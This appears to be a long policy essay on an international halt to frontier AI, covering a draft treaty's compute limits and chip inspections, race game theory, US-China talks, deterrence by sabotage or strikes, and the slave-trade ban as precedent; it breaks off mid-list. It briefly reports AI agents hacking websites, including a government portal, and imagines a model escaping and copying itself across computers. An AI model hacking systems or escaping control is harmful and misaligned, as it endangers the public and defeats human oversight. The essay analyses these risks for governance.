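The treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, so the restrictions also cover much weaker systems. They depend on how much computation a training run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

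| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is low: DeepSeek used about three times as much to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training them.

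Countries would have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips into sites open to inspection. The rule would cover any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

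Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is practical because few companies make them. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily sign as a state. But it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the drafters suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

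The treaty's most contentious part would ban research that advances general AI or makes cheating easier, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the compute limits. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering.

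The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each had a veto. A technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

### What people could keep using

People could keep using existing models, which would spare most of the economy a sudden loss. However, a firm with its own large servers would have to move them to a monitored site. Developers could still build specialised systems for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

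The treaty would do much less to protect investors, who have paid for data centres and shares because they expect better models. Developers could still earn money by selling access to existing models, and demand for those models could keep growing, but developers could no longer expect to sell far more capable ones. The drafters accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also suggest that the US government could take over private chips under its constitutional power to seize property for public purposes, which would require it to compensate the owners.

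Scher and colleagues warn that governments would have to control inference, as well as halt training, once a finished model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. Models may already do some of that work. METR attributed much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. A company could use the same models for banned research while appearing to serve ordinary customers.

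A halt agreed now might therefore have to withdraw the strongest models or monitor what people do with them. Withdrawing only the newest models would cause little disruption if it happened early, as with Fable 5, but probably much more once people had spent a year or two building their work around them.

### How each country would check the other

Treaty inspectors would have to find the chips and verify that nobody was using them for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to do both, assuming that the violator would be a well-funded government.

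| Method | What inspectors would learn | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are still in place | Usable at once, with access to the sites |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Limits on data leaving a group of chips | Whether the group could join a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology, with access to the sites |
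| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether chips are doing the declared work | One version possible in under two years |
| Repeating a sample of past work | Whether a data centre's records are honest | Needs a data centre that both countries trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether anyone is hiding a project | Well established in other fields |

Limiting the data that leaves a group of chips is among the most promising methods because a model answering customers sends out little more than text, while chips exchange far more data during training. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could then serve customers but would be almost useless for a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors would need to check the equipment but not the company's code.

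Inspectors would learn more by rerunning a sample of a data centre's past work. The data centre would record everything its chips did, and inspectors would check whether the new results matched the record. The operator would then have to show that any unexplained chip time was too short for a banned training run. This is difficult if the operator can combine several sites, since a few thousand chips at each might be enough. Rivals would also have to trust the data centre that did the checking with their trade and military secrets.

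Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the verification methods would take years to develop, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them. Nvidia now has tracking software, but China would be very unlikely to accept an American company's software as proof of where American chips were, so a treaty would probably rely heavily on inspections at first.

Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the START I treaty, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads each. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors more than 700 declared nuclear sites.

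These precedents are better evidence that states will admit inspectors than that inspectors could enforce a halt to AI. Warheads have no civilian use, but the chips that run commercial AI services can also train a forbidden model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The world has survived those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive even one country building superintelligence.

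### The argument for racing

Critics of a halt often argue that it goes against the individual interests of the United States and China, even if both would be better off stopping. If the United States expects China to pause, it can race ahead and win a decisive lead. If it expects China to race, it must race too or fall behind. Racing is the better choice in both cases, and China can reason the same way, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

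The argument depends on how bad the worst outcome is. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats while the other cooperates gets the best result. But a country that raced alone could lose control of its own superintelligence and be destroyed along with everyone else. If leaders thought this likely enough, they would prefer to pause as long as the other country did too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when this happens. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group. In their model, each of two states chooses to race or to pause for safety. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe costs both states C. If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing when

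C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × L − 1

Here r is the chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, L is a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and σ is uncertainty about the technology. As σ rises, racing does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

Suppose the states are equally capable, so L is 0.5, and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. Roussel and colleagues put r at 15%, based on surveys in which experts disagreed widely, and use 0.1 for σ in one of their cases. The right side is then 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. Pausing is the better choice if a catastrophe would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

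The table applies the model to a case where the loss from a catastrophe is twice the gain from victory, then changes one assumption at a time. Each figure is one state's expected payoff as a share of the gain from a safe victory.

| What the two states do | Starting case | Gain from winning doubled | Risk believed to be 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, its rival pauses | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
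| This state pauses, its rival races | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Both race | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

In the starting case, the catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. A state whose rival pauses gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.45 by racing, so a joint pause is stable. If the gain from winning doubles, the catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, and racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Lowering the believed risk to 5% has the same effect, because a joint pause would then be stable only if the catastrophe were at least 2.93 times as bad as victory is good. That threshold assumes that a less risky race is also slower. If leaders believed that the risk was 5% but that racing was as fast as before, the threshold would be about 6.8.

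Even in the starting case, a state should race if it expects its rival to race. It needs to be about 79% sure that the rival will pause before pausing is the better choice, which is why verification matters so much. Pausing while the rival raced would be better only if a catastrophe were almost nine times as bad as victory is good.

Economic dependence could easily change the result. The model includes no separate economic cost for pausing, and in the starting case a joint pause beats racing alone by only 0.05, or 5% of the gain from winning. If a pause did more economic damage than that, racing would be the better choice. A government facing an election might consider a fall in AI share prices that damaging.

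A lead also makes a joint pause harder. Suppose one state has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader would join a pause if a catastrophe were at least 0.39 times as bad as victory is good, but the follower would join only if it were at least 2.79 times as bad. In the starting case, the follower would race to catch up, and the leader would then race as well.

The model fits a pause for safety work better than the draft treaty. In the model, one state still wins safely after both pause, whereas under the treaty there might be no winner for decades. Whether a state would benefit from a halt that long would depend on how much it valued the present balance of power.

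Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that competition still dominates but think a pause may be closer than people assume, because fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite experts' warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Much of this evidence predates the current American administration. Scientists' and voters' fears also affect this competition only if they change what leaders believe or do.

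### Where diplomacy stands

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. None of the measures they have announced limits the training of AI models.

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would include sharing methods for testing models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

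After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

Trump has made differing statements about going further. Days after the September summit, he said that working with Xi to govern AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). In November he told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). This is unusually direct evidence that dependence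 on AI investment limits what an American president will consider.

His administration has been more consistent in opposing international regulators. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that it planned to press other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. China sounds more favourable to international oversight. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, and China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, has called for stronger regulation and cooperation across borders.

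The leader is the one resisting, which is roughly the opposite of what the model by Roussel and colleagues predicts. Trump may believe the risk is low or the gain enormous. China also has more to gain from a halt than the model assumes, because it is short of chips and the draft treaty would end the American lead. Chinese officials can support regulation in general terms without giving anything up, so their statements are weak evidence that China would accept inspectors in its data centres.

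On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation on AI. Amodei wanted countries to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, adopt common testing standards, improve verification and report serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). These measures would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model, though better verification could later support a halt.

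Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, went further at the same meeting. He told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race results from the companies' own choices (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). That is partly true, but if one company stopped, its competitors could continue, so a halt would also require governments to restrain them.

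British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to reach a pact on AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an enikos.gr summary of a Politico report. Few people know what the pact would contain, and it would need the support of the United States and China. Without them, the other countries would have some leverage only if the Netherlands and South Korea were willing to withhold the chipmaking machines and memory that their companies supply.

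### Could a crisis open the way?

Chatham House argues that lasting international rules may have to wait for a crisis. This fits the model, because a crisis could make leaders believe the risk is higher and expect more damage. Two states that had been racing might then each prefer to pause.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is an encouraging precedent, though it made the nuclear arms race safer without ending it. Within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but they kept testing underground and building weapons. The response to AI so far has been similar. OpenAI's agents hacked several websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The United States and China then agreed on a channel for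 communicating about AI incidents, but not on any limits on AI.

A crisis could also worsen the rivalry if each country blamed the other. Bessent has already called Chinese models dangerous and argued that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. An attack by a Chinese model would strengthen that argument, whereas an accident at an American company might do more to persuade Washington to accept limits.

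Scher and colleagues want a treaty text ready before a crisis, because leaders would then have little time to negotiate hundreds of technical details. They also propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. The incident channel and shared testing methods could serve as early steps, although neither government presents them that way.

### The main objections

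**Secret programmes.** A government could hide chips and train a forbidden model. The treaty's supporters reply that a large project uses a lot of electricity and needs many specialists, any of whom might talk. This is persuasive for a project as large as today's biggest data centres, but less so for a small one. A thousand hidden H100s running at half speed would exceed the upper training limit in about three weeks. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already moved hundreds of times as many into China, so inspectors could easily miss a thousand. One such run would probably not produce superintelligence, because the limit is deliberately low, but a state could keep training for years.

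A country could also abandon the treaty openly and use the chips it had been allowed to keep. Scher and colleagues considered requiring countries to destroy their chips, which might force a country that broke the treaty to spend a decade rebuilding. They rejected this so that people could keep using existing AI. They propose instead to keep chips where other countries could monitor them and, as a last resort, disable them.

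**Algorithmic progress.** Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic improvement that Barnett cites, threefold a year, an unmonitored training run of 10²² FLOP a little over four years from now could match what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is estimated to have cut it by a factor of about seven.

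The drafters propose restricting research and lowering the computing limits if progress continues. Restricting research has become harder now that AI does some of it. Inspectors can interview several thousand scientists, but they would also need to know what AI agents were working on in data centres permitted to run them. If the limits kept falling, they would eventually apply to home computers, which the drafters say governments should not monitor even if they could.

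A government could abuse the treaty's monitoring powers by using chip registers and interviews with researchers to control its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be worse, because without a treaty a handful of people might control it and gain power over everyone else. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight. Their comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is 50 years away would see new surveillance powers now in return for protection against a distant danger. The chip rules would affect few individuals, since hardly anyone owns 16 H100s, but the research rules would limit what scientists may study. Whistleblowers would be much safer in some countries than in others, so the treaty might be easier to enforce in democracies.

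The drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods work, and governments can prevent misuse. The world would then develop more powerful AI through one monitored project. The drafters think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to plan for a longer one because leaders could shorten it later.

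Loosening the limits under an international halt may prove harder than its drafters expect, because the United States and China would both have to agree. A country that benefited from the halt could refuse even after the danger had passed. Some researchers hope to shorten the halt by having AI do the alignment work, but the drafters object that an AI capable of this might itself be too dangerous to trust.

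The halt could just as easily end too soon. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, but Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed two years later. A halt to AI would face the same danger whenever one country began to think it could win the race.

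## Military enforcement against AI projects

If a country left a halt, or never joined one, other countries could try to stop its AI work by hacking its training runs, cutting off its electricity or bombing its data centres. In *TIME* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that countries that had agreed to a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers would threaten such attacks even without a moratorium, because none of them could let a rival build superintelligence alone.

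### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state with the only superintelligence might become strong enough to disarm every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. In their view, if every great power expects this, none will openly bid for dominance. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

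MAIM's resemblance to nuclear deterrence is limited. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack first, while its rival's project is still under way. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

The attacks would follow an escalation ladder. A state might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and then fire missiles at data centres or the power plants that supply them. The last step would be to attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest attacks would give the rival a chance to back down. To limit the harm, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to build data centres far from cities, accept inspections, and spare sites that only run consumer services.

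For military enforcement to work, a state must detect a dangerous AI project in time and know which step should trigger an attack. It must also be able to reach the targets, convince its rival that it would strike, and keep the fighting limited. Critics have raised doubts about all five requirements.

### Seeing the danger in time

Spies can count chips and data centres, but those numbers don't show how well a developer uses its hardware. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model. The model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because DeepSeek had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

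Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, and recommend an attack. Or they might miss an important new model design and do nothing until China had won. Better spying would make both mistakes less likely, but an agent who could see how close a laboratory was to superintelligence could probably steal its methods too. Each country would therefore work hard to keep the other's agents out.

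Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, which he and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to respond, since some researchers think a recursion could produce superintelligence within weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months to years, which would be long enough to disrupt the recursion.

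A bigger difficulty is that AI takes over research gradually. A laboratory could hand over half its research to AI, then 70%, then 90%, and no single increase would seem worth a war. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, but nobody can say exactly when such help would become recursive self-improvement.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This comparison is only partly convincing, because a vague threat works best when the offence is obvious. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but a recursion could begin inside a data centre with no change visible from outside.

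Inspections would make it easier to tell whether a rival had crossed the line, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of attack to persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, such as at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other countries could detect these activities more easily, but a state that enforced such a line would be trying to prevent advanced AI altogether, and everyone would lose some of its benefits.

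### Could sabotage stop a large project?

Frontier AI projects are currently easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the projects' data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily bury them. Most laboratories also have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Barnett adds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

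Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, disagrees, writing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The number of targets an attacker would need to hit depends on its aim. A few strikes might interrupt one training run, but ending a country's AI research would take many more, because trained models can do research on small groups of chips.

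Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but developers could recover from many of them because they monitor training closely and save copies of the model that they could return to. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. In war games about a race to superintelligence, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects. David Abecassis writes in an essay that he has seen this slow both countries down but never stop either, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

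Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. The threat of sabotage could push a rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on defence instead of research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects deterrence to slow AI without permanently halting it. But it warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

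### Would anyone believe the threat?

A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to a threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and suffers the attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a determined state might therefore carry on. Suppose its leaders think superintelligence would be worth ten times what the project costs. Even if they expected a rival to destroy the project 80% of the time, they would on average get back twice what they spent. Sabotage alone would deter them only if they expected it to work more than 90% of the time.

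To deter such a state, its rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. MIRI notes that this would mean attacking targets unrelated to AI, which is much more likely to start a war.

The threatening state could also decide not to carry out its threat. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, assumes that the United States is ahead in AI and China is threatening sabotage. The paper points out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. American leaders might expect this and dismiss the threat as a bluff.

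A state could escalate gradually to make its threat more believable before it did anything drastic. But each step would also give the other side a reason to retaliate.

### Keeping the conflict limited

Arnold fears that each country would consider striking first because it expected the other to. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues similarly warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that talks, inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would reduce them. They are right that a frightened government might bomb a rival's data centre even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that adopted MAIM as policy would have to prepare such attacks in advance, and its rivals would probably notice.

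Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, puts rough numbers on the argument:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both happened, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war.

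Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that this kind of conflict slows AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, so by these figures the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. All three numbers are one researcher's guesses, but judging by them, MAIM seems plausible but unreliable.

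Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also keep up in AI and make its systems harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and protecting them. Mazarr thinks such a strategy could work because superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when a rival must act or be conquered. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also relies on making AI infrastructure more resilient.

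Making data centres resilient to attack has a serious drawback if governments may later want to halt AI development, because a hidden data centre is as hard for inspectors to find as for bombers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests an international ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. The ban would leave AI projects more exposed to attack, but it would help states trust one another not to run secret projects.

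### Force under a treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows attacks on AI projects. These "Protective Actions" could include cyberattacks, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware. MAIM and the treaty differ in who decides that a project is dangerous, and on what evidence.

| | MAIM | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop a rival from gaining dominance | Stop anyone from building superintelligence |
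| What triggers an attack | A project that a rival considers too threatening | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence that breaks the treaty's rules |
| Main source of evidence | Spying, plus any inspections that rivals accept | Inspections, chip registers, whistleblowers and spying |
| Usual first response | Covert sabotage | Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council |
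| Later review | None required | The treaty's executive council judges whether the attack was necessary and proportionate |

A state that attacked under the treaty would have to announce publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a state that followed these rules.

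These limits would be hard to apply to the United States and China, because either could veto a council finding that it had attacked without good reason. A country that never joined the treaty would also have made no promise not to retaliate. The treaty's use of force would therefore work best against a weaker country that both superpowers wanted to stop.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a leader who didn't believe in the danger would hesitate to defy a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia. Barnett adds that governments worried enough to halt their own AI would probably also be worried enough to enforce the halt on others. That is reasonable when the offender is weak, but bombing a nuclear power would take far more resolve than closing down a training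 run at home.

### Osirak and Iran

Two attacks on nuclear programmes show what force might achieve. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The raid was a complete military success, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions was much less clear.

In "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Saddam Hussein then started a secret one, which tried to enrich uranium rather than produce plutonium in a reactor. This route was slower and more difficult, so Israel may have gained some time. But Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.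 Western intelligence agencies had missed much of it.

An AI developer might respond to an air strike as Iraq did, by hiding its next project. This would be harder than it was for Iraq, unless training across many small sites became practical. In that case, a strike could push developers towards such distributed projects, which inspectors are least likely to find.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites on June 13, 2025. Nine days later the United States hit the enrichment plant at Natanz, another inside a mountain at Fordow, and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

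If Anyone Builds It cites the American strike on Iran as a precedent for enforcing an AI ban. The strike shows that a government will use force to stop a technology it fears, but it is weaker evidence that force works. The bombing destroyed machinery, but Iran still had its scientists and perhaps its uranium. By the start of March 2026, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

An attacker who destroyed a data centre would face a similar problem, because a copy of the model could survive elsewhere. But the chips might be harder to replace than Iran's centrifuges. A strike could therefore delay the next model considerably but do little about an existing one. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so both cases are also poor guides to what would happen if the United States and China attacked each other.

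### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think this covers an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend it to a danger that might appear later.

Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, arguing that superintelligence would be so dangerous, and might arrive so quickly, that states may have to act first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. Most lawyers would probably reject both claims today, because training a model is not an armed attack. Israel also claimed self-defence for its raid on Osirak, which the Security Council unanimously condemned.

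The UN Security Council could authorise an attack on an AI project. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so the council could not realistically approve an attack against any of them.

### Drones strike Amazon's data centres

Early on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. A drone also landed close enough to a third site, in Bahrain, to damage it. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that this may have been the first time anyone targeted data centres in a war.

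The drone strikes damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply, Amazon said in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). About 60 of its cloud services went down in the region. People had trouble with banking, payments, ride-sharing and food delivery, and companies lost business software. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

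Amazon responded mainly by helping customers move their work to data centres elsewhere. It did so again later that month, when drone activity disrupted its services in Bahrain a second time. The company did not say whether this incident had damaged its buildings, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). Iran also threatened other data centres in the region.

The attacks show that drones can disable a large company's data centres, at least when the sites are within range and poorly defended from the air. They are much weaker evidence about whether force could stop a frontier AI project, because the damaged sites ran ordinary cloud services. Customers can often restart those services on spare machines in another country, but a developer that lost one of the world's largest groups of AI chips would struggle to replace it.

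They are also a poor test of escalation, because the United States was already at war with Iran. An attack on an American data centre in peacetime could provoke a much stronger reaction.

### How dependence raises the stakes

Dependence on AI gives states a reason not to attack data centres. An attack meant to stop a training run could also cut off hospitals, banks and shops that rely on the same chips. The Gulf outages were a small example. The harm would spread to other countries that used the same services, and perhaps to the attacker's own companies. Delaney warns that the victim might see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power.

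Building training sites away from those that serve customers, as Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest, would reduce the harm an attack does to customers. But a company that owns expensive chips has good reason to use them for whichever job pays best. It might also serve some customers from a training site to deter attacks by increasing the harm they would do.

Dependence also gives states a stronger reason to attack a rival's AI projects. When a country's factories, armed forces and intelligence agencies all use AI, each improvement in its models makes it more powerful, and its rivals have more to fear from falling behind. The country also has more to lose by stopping, so it is less likely to give in to a threat.

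Military use also makes commercial data centres more attractive targets. The American armed forces run an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, though they have not said whether the Gulf attacks affected them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that analysts expect such attacks to become part of war as AI's strategic role grows.

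The Collingridge dilemma also applies to military force. An early strike would do less economic damage, but the attacker would have weaker evidence that the project was dangerous.

Enforcement would do the most damage if a dangerous model had already escaped and was copying itself between computers. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme measures for that situation, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Either would also stop payments, communications and much of the rest of the economy, including businesses that had never used AI.

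## Britain's suppression of the Atlantic slave trade

In 1807 Britain outlawed the shipping of enslaved Africans to the Americas, a profitable business central to its own empire. It then spent about sixty years forcing other countries to give up the trade too. The case is relevant because of the political sacrifices the ban required and the way Britain enforced it abroad. The comparison does not imply that slavery and AI are morally alike.

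### Was the trade already dying?

British ships carried 52% of the Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, according to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape 1999). The sugar that enslaved people grew in Britain's Caribbean colonies was worth about 4% of national income. Merchants warned that if Parliament banned the trade, Liverpool would fall as fast as it had risen and the Caribbean colonies would be ruined (Eltis and Engerman 2000).

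If the slave trade was already dying when Britain banned it, the ban is weak evidence about whether states can restrict a growing industry such as AI. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain's Caribbean colonies had been in decline since American independence. In his account, they grew too much sugar and depended on a protected British market, so by 1807 abolition suited British capitalism.

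Seymour Drescher replied to Williams in *Econocide* (1977) using trade figures, as Williams had. Trade between Britain and the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The West Indian share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% between 1803 and 1807, and the long decline began only well after the ban. On this evidence, Britain damaged a healthy part of its economy by banning the slave trade.

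Most historians now side with Drescher on the long-term trend, but parts of Williams's argument still have support. The historian David Brion Davis, reviewing the debate in The New York Review of Books, noted that Drescher had not explained why so many people at the time thought the colonies were failing. David Beck Ryden's *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2001) argues that a crisis among sugar planters was critical to the timing of the ban. Wright (2020) defends Williams's view that British industry no longer needed slavery by the nineteenth century. Williams also claimed that slavery had helped Britain industrialise. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson's *Slavery, Capitalism and the Industrial Revolution* revives this idea.

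These findings are compatible because planters could have had a few bad years while their trade was near its peak. A law against them would have been easier to pass in those years, but a short crisis would not have made the ban cheap for the next sixty years.

### What the ban cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that ending the trade cost Britain an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They counted these losses:

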